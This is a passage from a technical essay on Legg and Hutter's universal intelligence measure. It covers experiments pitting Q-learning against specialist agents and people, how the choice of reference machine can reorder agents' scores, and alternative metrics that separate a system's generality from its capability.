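Another series of experiments, using a simplified version of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test, came closer to a contest between a specialist and a learner. The agent moves around a small network of cells with two characters, Good and Evil. Both repeat a fixed sequence of moves. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones, between −1 and 1, and the agent's score is its average reward per step. A random agent scores zero on average.

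Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), compared Q-learning with three agents that do not learn. One acted at random. The "trivial follower" moved to Good's cell if it could reach it, and otherwise moved at random while avoiding Evil. The "oracle" could see where Good and Evil were about to go. In this version, rewards lasted only one step, so an agent had to land in the same cell as Good to collect one.

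In a single environment with eight cells, the four agents settled at these averages over 10,000 steps:

| Agent | Approximate average reward |
|---|---|
| Random | 0 |
| Trivial follower | 0.5 |
| Q-learning | 0.625 |
| Oracle | 0.83 |

The follower is a simple specialist, because its programmer built in the strategy and its actions do not depend on the rewards it receives. It was ahead for most of the early steps, and Q-learning overtook it only slowly, by discovering the pattern in Good's moves. The same thing happened on average over 300 randomly generated environments with three, six or nine cells, and Q-learning took longer to catch up when there were more cells.

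Insa Cabrera also estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it. Q-learning did worse as complexity rose, while the other agents were hardly affected. Q-learning also did worse when he put all the agents into the same environment. The extra agents didn't change the best strategy, but they multiplied the number of situations in Q-learning's table.

The follower did much better than a protein model could do under Υ because the whole test lies inside its domain. It also benefits from being built to follow Good. If half of the environments swapped the two characters' rewards, the follower would chase Evil in those and lose as much as it gained in the others, while Q-learning would learn from its rewards which character to follow. The experiment shows three things that can make a specialist competitive with a learner: a domain with a lot of weight, a test that agrees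 with its built-in goal, and a short test. The follower would have won if Insa Cabrera had stopped the trials early.

### Humans against Q-learning

Legg and Hutter left open whether a weak learner that outscores a superhuman specialist would also outscore a person. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but noted that much of the brain is quite specialised, because it deals with information from the senses. They wondered whether a person's universal intelligence might be "not that high" compared with some learning algorithms, and said that only experiments could tell.

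Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues ran such an experiment with the same cells and characters in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011). They recruited 20 people aged 20 to 50 from a university department, including doctoral students and teaching staff. Each person did seven exercises, and Q-learning did the same ones. The first exercise had three cells and lasted 20 steps, and each later one added a cell and ten steps, up to nine cells and 80 steps. The exercises total 350 steps, or roughly 20 minutes at four seconds per step.

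The people saw coloured squares on a screen, with neutral symbols for the characters Good and Evil, so they had to work out from the rewards which was which. An upward arrow in a green circle meant a positive reward, and a downward arrow in a red circle meant a negative one. They were instructed to collect as much positive reward as possible but were given no explanation of the characters.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, with standard deviations of 0.122 and 0.150. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506), and neither was the effect of the number of cells. Both Q-learning and the people did worse when the characters' sequences of moves were more complex, as measured by compressed size. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.444 for Q-learning and −0.257 for the people.

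With only 20 people, an insignificant difference is weak evidence that people and Q-learning perform equally well. Q-learning also had an advantage, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen its two settings by trying 400 combinations, each on 1,000 sessions with similar environments. But the people could carry over what they learned from one exercise to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time. More steps would probably not have helped the people relative to Q-learning, which needs many interactions to reach its best performance.

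Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, because the scores did not represent the real difference in intelligence between Q-learning and people. They attributed this to the distribution of environments. A universal distribution gives high probability to very simple patterns and leaves almost no room for rich interaction, even in environments with a high K. They wanted tests that give more weight to social abilities, environments that react to the agent, and building on earlier knowledge. In a follow-up, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) state that the test fails to place people and simple agents on the same scale, and they suggest adding other intelligent agents to the environments.

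This objection rests on the belief that people are much more intelligent than Q-learning, which the test result contradicts. Someone who accepted Υ as the definition of intelligence could not make it, and would have to say that people score about as well as a lookup table on tasks like these. Legg and Veness take a middle position. They suspect that the result came from the environments' simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. They also think the experiment differed significantly from the universal measure because it did not draw its environments from a universal reference machine.

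A test in which Q-learning ties with university staff measures little of what the staff know or of the abilities they use in their work. If Q-learning also beat a wrapped protein model on such a test, that would be consistent with the inequality but would not show that Q-learning was more capable in any everyday sense.

### Language models and interactive games

Current general-purpose systems are far stronger than Q-learning, and some recent tests put them in unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, designed its ARC-AGI-3 test specifically for agents and based it on playing video games, according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. In the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best frontier model scored 0.50%, although people can solve all the environments. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's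 standard software around it, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Legg and Hutter's setting than a written exam is, because the agent has to act and observe the results. But its designers chose the games, whereas Υ includes every computable environment and weights each by its simplicity. A high score is therefore good evidence of flexibility but weak evidence about the size of G. In experiments with rewards in a language model's context, Kwon and colleagues found that true rewards rarely helped more than false ones, which raises a separate doubt. A model can do well in new games by using prior knowledge, but under a symmetric measure that adds nothing to its score unless the model also responds to its rewards.

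### Why protein and weather tasks never come up

No AIQ trial or cell-and-character experiment has included a protein or weather task. The cell environments cannot contain one because they are networks of at most nine cells in which two characters repeat fixed moves. AIQ draws its environments from a universal language that can in principle express any task, but its step limit and sampling both exclude protein and weather tasks.

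A trial of 100,000 cycles at 1,000 steps each gives an environment's program 10^8 steps in total. The classical simulation of a folding protein described earlier needs about 6 × 10^20 force calculations. That is six trillion times as many as the program could do, even if it could spread the work over the whole trial and BF could do each calculation in one step.

A program that stores the answer would finish in time, but it would be too long to turn up by chance in the 10,000 draws that Legg and Veness made. The sequence and structure of one protein of 100 amino acids take about 1,800 bits. Each of BF's nine instructions can carry at most about 3.2 bits, so the program would need more than 560 of them. If the instructions and the end marker are equally likely, each further instruction makes a program ten times less likely to be drawn, so this one would come up less than once in 10^560 draws.

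A trial of 100,000 cycles is too short for weather forecasting. The environment normally sends one observation symbol per cycle, and AIFS ENS starts from a grid of more than 500,000 points. At one symbol per point, the trial would end before the environment had sent a fifth of one surface temperature map.

Raising the step limit, as Legg and Veness did without measurable effect, would not add such tasks to the sample, because it would still consist almost entirely of short programs. The tests can therefore give evidence about the learner's lead G on one reference machine, but not about the domain weight W, because a finite sample would give an estimate of zero whether W was 2^(−40) or 2^(−300).

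## How the choice of reference machine changes the specialist's score

Protein tasks never come up in the AIQ test, partly because they need long programs in BF. In a language with a built-in instruction for protein folding, the same tasks would have short programs and a large weight. Υ depends on the choice of reference machine in the same way.

### What the invariance theorem protects

Kolmogorov complexity survives a change of machine because of the invariance theorem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives it in this form: for any two universal machines there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

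K₁(x) − c ≤ K₂(x) ≤ K₁(x) + c

The constant c is the length of the translator between the two machines. If c is 1,000 bits, the complexity of a 50-bit object can be completely different on the two machines, but the complexity of a million-bit object differs by at most 0.1%. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field usually treat the choice of machine as unimportant and prove only results that hold for every machine.

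The intelligence score uses 2^(−K), so a constant added to K becomes a factor of up to 2^c in an environment's weight. Adding up the environments gives

2^(−c) Υ₁(π) ≤ Υ₂(π) ≤ 2^c Υ₁(π)

where Υ₁ and Υ₂ are the scores on the two machines. If c is only 10, an agent that scores 0.2 on one machine could score anything from 0.0002 to nearly 1 on the other.

Rankings are even less protected, because a new machine can give more weight to environments where the specialist does well and less to those where the learner does well. The theorem guarantees that the learner stays ahead only if its score is more than 2^(2c) times the specialist's, or about a million times for c = 10. If the specialist scores 0.2, the learner's assumed lead of 2^(−12) makes its score only about 1.001 times as large. Even with a one-bit translator, the theorem would not rule out a change in order. Legg and Hutter cautioned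 that a different machine can change the relative intelligence of agents.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises the same problem for AI researcher François Chollet's measure, which rates how efficiently a system acquires skills. An "allegedly innocent additive constant" makes the result depend heavily on the language.

Changing the reference machine does less harm in pure prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite a result about Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by weighting possible explanations by simplicity. On a sequence without randomness, its number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so a change of machine adds only a constant number of errors. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it predicted, but an agent may lose all its later reward through one wrong action, and it never sees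 what reward the other actions would have brought. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem for AIXI is possible.

### A machine for one task

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how much a machine can favour a single task. For any environment and any margin, he constructs a universal machine on which every agent's score is half its reward in that environment, plus less than the margin. Applied to a folding environment, with a margin of about a millionth, the machine works like this:

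| Program | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the folding environment |
| Between one and 20 zeros, then a 1 | Produces nothing |
| 21 zeros, then any program p | Runs p as the old machine would |

The folding environment now has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2. The other environments each need 21 extra bits, and their combined weight is less than one two-millionth. A protein model that earns 0.9 in the folding environment scores 0.45. A learner that earns 0.05 there scores 0.025, however well it does elsewhere.

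The new machine can run any program, so it is universal and the invariance theorem holds for it. The theorem's constant is large only because the old machine needs a full description of the folding environment to simulate the new one.

### A machine for one policy

Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy and any margin, one can build a universal machine on which the policy scores within that margin of the highest possible score. Their framework differs slightly from that of Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper. It discounts rewards instead of capping the total, includes somewhat more environments, and lets the agent act first.

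The proof merges all environments into one, the universal mixture ξ, which behaves like an environment drawn at random according to the weights. An agent's Υ is then its expected reward in ξ. Let π be a wrapped protein model with a constant fallback. The construction has three steps:

1. Define a new environment, ν, that sends the same signals as ξ, with the same probabilities, as long as the agent does exactly what π would do.
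2. From the first action that π would not have taken, ν pays zero forever. It can check each action because π is a program, and ν can run its own copy.
3. Make a new mixture in which ν has weight 1/2 and ξ has weight ε/2, where ε is a small number.

Every environment still has a positive weight, so the new mixture is universal too.

Suppose ε is 0.01. While an agent behaves like the protein model, ν and ξ are indistinguishable, so the odds between them stay at 100 to 1 in favour of ν. If the agent departs from the protein model's behaviour, it gets no further reward in ν. It has about a 1% chance of being in ξ instead, where it could get at most 1, so its expected reward from departing is less than 0.01. If it keeps behaving like the protein model, it can expect whatever reward the protein model would still get in ξ. As long as that is more than 0.01, the best action is the one the protein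 model would take.

If the protein model scored 0.2 on the old machine, it now scores 0.505 × 0.2, or about 0.1. Any agent whose first action differs from the protein model's scores at most 0.005, even if it earned nearly full reward in every environment of the old mixture. A more accurate protein model would get no further reward from ν after the first protein for which its coordinates differed from the old model's. Leike and Hutter point out that a policy of doing nothing can get nearly the highest score on a suitable machine.

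AIXI also depends on a reference machine, because it weights its hypotheses by simplicity. It is guaranteed the highest score only when the measure uses the same machine. An AIXI built on the machine just described would imitate the protein model as long as it expected more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter use one of the worst policies in place of the protein model, which brings AIXI's score as close to the minimum as they like.

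Changing the measure's reference machine can also lower AIXI's score while AIXI itself stays the same. Suppose AIXI's first action is the letter A, and the new machine puts 99% of the weight on an environment that gives full reward to any agent that starts with something else and no reward to one that starts with A. AIXI then scores at most 0.01. The wrapped protein model starts with a blank, so it scores at least 0.99, as does an agent that only ever sends blanks.

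Another reference machine gives every agent the same score when only the first m actions matter. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are two possible actions. Each program begins with m bits, and the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one wherever the corresponding bit is 1. All strings of m bits have the same weight, so the actions that reach the environment are effectively coin tosses, whatever the agent does. Every agent, including the protein model and AIXI, therefore gets the score that a random agent had on the old machine.

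Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. Their theorems do show that universality alone puts almost no limit on how a reference machine ranks agents. But Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and nobody would choose one for a real test.

### How short a code folding needs

A much milder bias is enough to put the specialist ahead of the weak learner. Suppose a new machine has a short code for one folding environment, with weight q, and multiplies all other weights by 1 − q. Such a mixture is still universal. If the specialist earns 0.9 more than the learner in the folding environment and trails by the assumed 2^(−12) elsewhere, it overtakes the learner when

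0.9q > (1 − q) × 2^(−12)

So q must be more than about 2.7 × 10^(−4). An 11-bit code has a weight of 4.9 × 10^(−4), which is enough, but a 12-bit code has a weight of 2.4 × 10^(−4), which is slightly too small.

The threshold depends on the learner's lead elsewhere, which nobody knows:

| Learner's lead elsewhere | Weight that folding needs | Longest code that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00007 | 0.00008 | 13 bits |
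| 2^(−12), or about 0.00024 | 0.00027 | 11 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 6 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 bits |

On such a machine, the model's accuracy does affect its score. A less accurate model that earned only 0.2 more than the learner in the folding environment would need that environment to have a 9-bit code.

Eleven bits is enough to pick one item from a list of 2,048, so folding would have to be about as easy to name as one of 2,048 built-in tasks. The optimistic estimate for a machine without built-in chemistry was 1,000 bits. If folding really takes 1,000 bits on that old machine, the invariance theorem implies that the old machine needs a translator of at least 989 bits to run the new machine's programs. The translator is this long because the designer has moved the description of folding from the environment into the new machine.

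The code also covers only one version of the task, so it adds little or nothing to the score of a specialist whose wrapper uses a different output format.

### Short codes on a symmetric machine

On a symmetric machine, giving the folding environment a short code does not raise the score of a model that ignores rewards. The environment's dual, which is the same except that its rewards are negated, has an equally short code, so the two contributions to the score cancel.

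A wrapper that sends only blanks after its first punishment does benefit. In the earlier example, it gained a total of 0.45 from the folding environment and its dual, so if the two share a weight of q equally, they add 0.225q to its score. For the wrapper to beat a learner that scores 2^(−12), q would have to be about 0.0011, so the pair would need the combined weight of a 9-bit code.

Under a symmetric reference machine, a specialist that ignores reward, such as the protein model, always scores zero, but its rank can still change. The cautious agent described earlier, which abandons an action after one punishment, lost 1/4 in both a certain game and its dual. A symmetric machine can give these two games 90% of the total weight, in which case the cautious agent scores at most −0.125 and ranks below the protein model.

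### The search for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by its number of states and symbols. A Turing machine's rules form a table with an entry for every combination of state and symbol, and each entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state. A machine with 10 states and 4 symbols has 40 entries with 80 possible values each, so its table holds about 253 bits. If describing folding takes 1,000 bits on an ordinary machine, a machine this small cannot have that description built in and assign it an 11-bit code. But a designer could still choose a small machine that favours something simple, such as a particular first action.

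Leike and Hutter consider a similar test, which requires short translators in both directions. For the machine built around the protein model, with ε at 0.01, running old programs on the new machine takes only 7 extra bits. Running the new machine's programs on the old one requires a copy of the protein model, which could take more than 100 million bits if the model is about as complex as its training data. The test would therefore reject this machine, but it would accept a similar one built around an agent that always sends blanks, because that agent's program is tiny. Leike and Hutter also note that someone still has to choose the machine on which to measure the translators.

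Markus Müller tried to avoid an arbitrary choice of reference machine. As Leike and Hutter describe it, he started from the probability that one universal machine simulates another, which depends on the length of the translator. He then looked for a stationary distribution, a set of weights for the machines that stays the same when each machine's weight is redistributed to the machines it simulates. Such weights would have shown which machines are natural, but Müller found that no stationary distribution exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer to the same problem. If some class of machines has properties desirable for induction, that class cannot allow arbitrary weights.

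Giving all environments equal weight makes the measure useless. Hibbard considers environments that have a fixed, finite number of states and never return to an earlier state. He proves that if these all have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This happens because for every environment that gives a high reward for some action in some state, there is another that differs only in giving a low reward there. The protein model, the learner and a constant agent would therefore tie. A useful measure needs some bias towards environments in which the past helps predict the future.

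There is little experimental evidence on ordinary machines. In the AIQ test, small changes to BF did not change the learners' ranking. Legg and Veness call this one data point, though they are encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they tried. They expect a machine based on the programming language Lisp to favour environments that can be described compactly in terms of lists, and one based on Prolog to favour environments with logical rules. Neither language has chemistry built in, so a folding environment would still need a long program, and the comparison would still depend on the learner's lead in other environments.

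Another option is to replace the single score with a property that does not depend on the reference machine. One candidate is weak asymptotic optimality, which requires that, in every computable environment, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best possible one shrink to zero on average over time. Leike and Hutter cite an agent called BayesExp that has this property on any machine. The protein model lacks it because its constant fallback never adapts to a game that rewards a different action. The table learner also lacks it because it never learns to alternate, so the criterion does not separate the two. Leike and Hutter also doubt that the criterion is a good one. An agent can meet it by entering a trap where all actions are equally bad, and BayesExp explores even when it knows that doing so will probably lose it a lot of reward.

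### Building the real world into the machine

Other proposals accept that every machine has a bias and try to choose a useful one. Hibbard recommends an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe most of the physical world. Legg and Veness mention a moderately complex machine that includes three-dimensional space and elementary physics, but warn that complex machines are much harder to develop. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) summarises work by Sunehag and Hutter, who start from one machine and construct better ones by making the most useful programs short.

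In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) suggest keeping the same reference machine and replacing K(μ) with the conditional complexity K(μ|D). This is the length of the shortest program for μ when the program can read some background knowledge D, which doesn't count toward its length. They give Wikipedia as an example of D.

How much this would help a protein model depends on what D contains. If D is the Protein Data Bank, an environment can look up real proteins and their structures instead of storing them or simulating physics, but its program still has to mark the answers. If the scoring rule takes 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, the environment's weight is about 10^(−722). If D also includes a finished scoring program, the environment needs little more than pointers. In a library of 100 million characters, one pointer takes about 27 bits, which gives a weight of 7 × 10^(−9).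 This is still about 30,000 times less than 2^(−12). For the specialist to outscore the learner, D would have to include protein folding in a list of a few thousand tasks, or the learner's lead elsewhere would have to shrink.

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, replaces the fixed simplicity weighting with chosen probabilities for environments and goals, and defines an agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" as its expected success relative to them. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, describes this as a slight generalization of Legg and Hutter's measure, since simplicity weighting is one possible choice. He also defines a version that accounts for the computation the agent uses.

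Goertzel's measure gives goals their own probabilities, so it can assign a high probability to laboratories wanting correct structures. The gains and losses from accuracy then no longer cancel. A designer could also include only a weather centre's tasks, but the score would then repeat ECMWF's own evaluations.

Some researchers doubt that the weights should be based on simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Hibbard points out that the razor applies to answers, whereas the programs in this measure serve as questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. But he adds that the weights must still shrink towards zero as complexity grows, because there are infinitely many environments.

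A reference machine that reflected the real world would raise the specialist's score. Folding and weather tasks would have much more weight, and they would involve natural proteins and the real map of the Earth, which the models were trained on. But the machine would also shorten the programs for driving, cooking, writing software, negotiating and many other tasks. Those tasks would gain weight too, and the weights still cannot add up to more than 1.

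Suppose the specialist earns 0.9 more than a general agent in its own domain. The general agent then comes out ahead if its average lead in all other environments is larger than these values:

| Domain's share of the total weight | Average lead the general agent needs elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| 1% | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.1 |

Nobody has measured what share of the total weight protein folding or weather forecasting would have. Given how many kinds of task the world contains, 10% for either seems far too high, and a fraction of 1% is easier to defend. At that share, a capable general agent would easily achieve the lead it needs to outscore the specialist.

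The table learner could lose almost all of its lead, because it improves only when it sees an observation again, and in a realistic environment the same camera image almost never occurs twice. The protein model could then overtake it. Legg and Hutter's ranking of a weak learner above a specialist is therefore less likely to hold on a realistic machine than on a simple one, even though the specialist would still earn almost no reward in most environments.

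Being useful in many places would not much widen the range of environments in which a specialist earns reward. A farmer benefits from a good weather forecast, but an environment that rewards harvesting at the right time gives no reward for a grid of temperatures. A weather model earns reward only in environments that send it an analysis of the current weather and accept a forecast in return.

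## Whether a low score shows that a system is narrow

On a reference machine with no special bias towards its domain, a protein or weather model with a constant fallback probably scores about the same as an agent that repeats one action forever. It is tempting to conclude from this that the model is narrow. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The system has a low universal intelligence score.
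2. Any system that performs well in a wide range of environments has a high score.
3. So the system does not perform well in a wide range of environments.
4. So the system is narrow.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but whether step 2 is true depends on what "a wide range" means. Step 2 is true almost by definition if the width of a range is its total simplicity weight, but false if it is the number of environments. An agent could earn full reward in 2^200 environments of 300 bits each, which is more environments than there are atoms in the Earth, and together they would add less than 10^(−30) to its score.

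Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because a system that does badly everywhere also satisfies step 3. A narrow system does badly in most places but well in a few, so the argument also needs the premise that the system performs very well somewhere. For a protein model, the evidence for that premise comes from CASP. Anyone who has the CASP results and knows that the model does nothing useful with other inputs can call it narrow without knowing its score.

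The original measure also doesn't define what counts as a low score, and even a random agent scores above zero. The most useful baseline is probably the score of an agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that acts at random.

### Five systems

Comparing five systems shows how far the argument can be trusted. The table learner's lead of 2^(−12) is the value assumed earlier, and W is the domain weight.

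| System | Original measure | Symmetric measure | Where it performs well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Low, but above 0 | 0 | Nowhere, except by luck |
| Table learner | About 2^(−12) above the random agent | Probably above 0 | Many very simple games |
| Frozen protein model, constant fallback | Within W of the constant agent | 0 | Protein structures |
| Frozen language model | Unknown | 0 if it never sees its rewards, otherwise unknown | Many tasks that people set in words |
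| Protein model, table learner as fallback | Within W of the table learner | Within 2W of the table learner | Very simple games and protein structures |

Inferring from a low score that a system is narrow gives the right answer for the frozen protein model but the wrong one for the random agent, which is incompetent and has no speciality. The table learner also scores low, only about 0.00024 above the random agent, but its small competence is spread over a great many games.

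The frozen language model is the most awkward case because it can translate, summarise and write code, yet without rewards in its context it ties with the protein model on a symmetric measure. Its score on the original measure might not reflect these abilities either. An environment that sets a task in a 100-character English sentence must contain or generate that sentence, which takes 800 bits at eight bits per character. Even if compression reduced this to 100 bits, the environment's weight would be only about 10^(−30). Most of the model's score would come from how it handles short games with unexplained symbols, and skill with English would count for about as little as skill with proteins.

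The last system contains the same protein network as the third and predicts structures equally well. Someone who judged only by the score would group it with the learner, even though its only impressive ability is protein prediction.

### Breadth and competence in one sum

Υ is misleading in these cases because it combines how many environments a system does well in with how well it does in them. Suppose the weights of all environments add up to 1. An agent that earns full reward in environments with a total weight of 0.01, and nothing elsewhere, scores 0.01, and so does an agent that earns a reward of 0.01 in every environment.

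Any average has this problem. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, gives an example with two agents and five tasks:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Agent A seems more general, since B fails one task completely, but their averages are identical.

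Υ also gives almost no credit for breadth within a complex domain. If a company extended a structure predictor so that it also predicted which molecules bind to a protein and designed new proteins, a biologist would consider it a much broader tool. Suppose each of the three tasks has one 300-bit environment, which is extremely optimistic, and the model earns 0.9 more than its fallback in each. The two new tasks then add 1.8 × 2^(−300), or about 9 × 10^(−91), to the score. On a symmetric measure, they add exactly zero if the model ignores rewards.

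Now suppose the company leaves the structure predictor unchanged and replaces its constant fallback with the table learner, a loop of perhaps a few dozen lines. The model's skill with proteins doesn't change, but its score rises by about 2^(−12), roughly 3 × 10^86 times the gain from covering the whole domain. An observer therefore can't tell from a rise in Υ whether a specialist has become better or broader at its own work.

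### Generality up to a level of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo separates the two quantities by sorting tasks by difficulty. Variance alone isn't enough to identify a specialist, because any competent agent will do better on easy tasks than on hard ones. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the idea, defines generality as "comprehensive performance up to a level of difficulty". Any agent with limited resources will fail above some level of difficulty, so a general agent is one that can do nearly everything below that level.

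The calculation starts by giving every task a difficulty h, a number from 0 upwards. An agent accomplishes a task if its expected result reaches a chosen threshold, for example a 70% chance of being right. Let p(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent accomplishes. Then:

Capability: ψ = ∫ p(h) dh

First moment: m = ∫ h p(h) dh

Spread: z = √(2m − ψ²)

Generality: γ = 1/z

Capability is the area under the curve p(h). An agent that accomplishes every task up to difficulty ψ and none above it has a first moment m = ψ²/2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. An agent with the same capability that fails some of those tasks but accomplishes some harder ones has a larger m, and so a larger spread.

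In an imaginary collection of tasks with difficulties up to 100, 2% of the tasks at each difficulty concern proteins. The protein model completes all of those and no others.

| System | Tasks accomplished | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Half of those up to difficulty 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Table learner | All up to 1, half from 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Protein model | 2% at every difficulty | 2 | 14 | 0.07 |
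| Protein model with the learner as fallback | Whatever either accomplishes | 4.0 | 13.8 | 0.07 |
| Strong general system | All up to 40, half from 40 to 42 | 41 | 1 | 1 |

The learner and the protein model have the same capability, but the learner is 14 times as general. The strong general system is exactly as general as the learner and about 20 times as capable. This reflects Hernández-Orallo's proof that adding a stretch of easier tasks that the agent always accomplishes raises its capability and leaves its generality unchanged.

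The two numbers have to be read together, because generality measures how even a system's abilities are, and an improvement can make them less even. The random agent has the highest generality in the table because it fails at almost everything, so its few successes are close together. Combining the protein model with the learner cuts the learner's generality from 1 to 0.07, even though the combined system can do everything the learner can and more.

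The result also depends on the collection of tasks. If only one task in a billion concerned proteins, the protein model's capability would be 0.0000001 and its generality about 316. A specialist whose domain is a tiny part of the collection looks like an agent that can do nothing, and Υ has the same problem. The scale used for difficulty matters too. Hernández-Orallo notes that switching to a logarithmic scale, for instance, changes the area under the curve but not the order of the tasks.

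By this metric, if two agents both have infinite generality, the more capable one accomplishes every task that the less capable one does, so one number is enough to compare them. Otherwise, each agent may succeed at tasks where the other fails. The organisers of a general video-game playing competition found that different programs were best at different games. The same is true of the learner and the protein model on their tasks, so ranking one above the other involves deciding which tasks matter more.

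Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a similar case for language models. They point out that two systems with the same average may behave quite differently, since one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They also take generality to be the reciprocal of spread, but with a different formula for the spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² p(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent accomplishes. Under this formula, an agent that accomplishes everything up to difficulty s has S² = s³/12, so its generality is 1.22 if it stops at difficulty 2 and only 0.014 if it stops at 40. The 2018 formula gives both agents infinite generality, but under this one an agent would become less general by learning to do harder tasks, which seems to defeat the purpose of measuring generality. Elsewhere in the same paper, Dhar and colleagues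 define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. Υ has the same form, so their definition has the weakness they identify in averages.

### Breadth as entropy

Goertzel takes a different approach in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* and defines "intellectual breadth" with entropy, a measure of how evenly something is distributed. A context is a combination of an environment, a goal and a stretch of time. For each context i, multiply the agent's competence cᵢ by the context's weight wᵢ, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

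pᵢ = wᵢcᵢ / Σ wⱼcⱼ

Breadth = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If all of an agent's competence is in one context, its breadth is 0 bits. If its competence is spread evenly over eight contexts of equal weight, its breadth is 3 bits. Dividing by the total removes the overall level of competence, and Goertzel calls breadth "largely orthogonal" to it. His definition of competence also divides the reward by the computing resources that the agent uses, which this example leaves out:

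| System | Competence with proteins | Competence in each of seven other contexts | Average | Breadth in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Table learner | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| Protein model | 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Protein model with the learner as fallback | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Strong general system | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 |

The protein model's average is slightly higher than the learner's, but their breadth values show how different the two systems are. As with the generality metric, a high breadth value doesn't imply competence, since the random agent is as broad as the strong general system.

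Unlike Υ, this measure can capture breadth within a domain. If structure, binding and design are three contexts of equal weight, a model that does all three equally well has a breadth of 1.6 bits, and one that only predicts structures has 0. But the figure depends on how finely the evaluator divides the contexts. If structure prediction were split into eight output formats of equal weight, a model that only predicts structures would have a breadth of 3 bits if it could write all eight equally well.

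Breadth also depends on the weights, which Goertzel leaves open. With Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights, a wrapped protein model would have almost exactly the same breadth as its fallback. The fallback collects some reward in simple games, which have so much more weight that the protein context's share of the total would be around 10^(−90). To describe a real specialist usefully, someone would have to choose contexts and weights that give its domain a noticeable share of the total, and that choice is as much a judgement as the choice of reference machine.

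### What researchers mean by "general"

Legg and Hutter intended specialists to score low, since they wanted a measure "as broad and encompassing as possible". By their definition, they are right to rank Deep Blue low. But the definition doesn't imply that every system with a low score is a specialist.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat the measure as a continuum. They describe human-level and superhuman intelligence in words and don't say what scores would count as either. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is superhuman in virtually all domains of human interest, and should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. This definition of ASI rules out AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo.

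Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaFold because of its profile of abilities, not because of a low score. They require a system to excel in virtually every domain, so a large gain in one domain can't make up for a loss in another, as it can in a weighted sum. With ideal algorithms, the Legg–Hutter score rises smoothly with computing power, but they expect real systems to be uneven, perhaps far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. They predict that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks.

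They also allow that a specialised algorithm may do better than AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale, on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to do better only when the set is broad enough and AIXI has received the same training data.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, would also deny that a protein model is intelligent, but for a different reason. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well had to learn to do so, which shows an ability to learn other things, whereas a chess program's skill reflects the intelligence of the researchers who made it. By the same reasoning, a frozen protein model's accuracy reflects its developers' work and the thousands of structures that biologists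 measured. Chollet accepts that performance at one task is the right measure when that task is the whole aim, as when a laboratory chooses a structure predictor.

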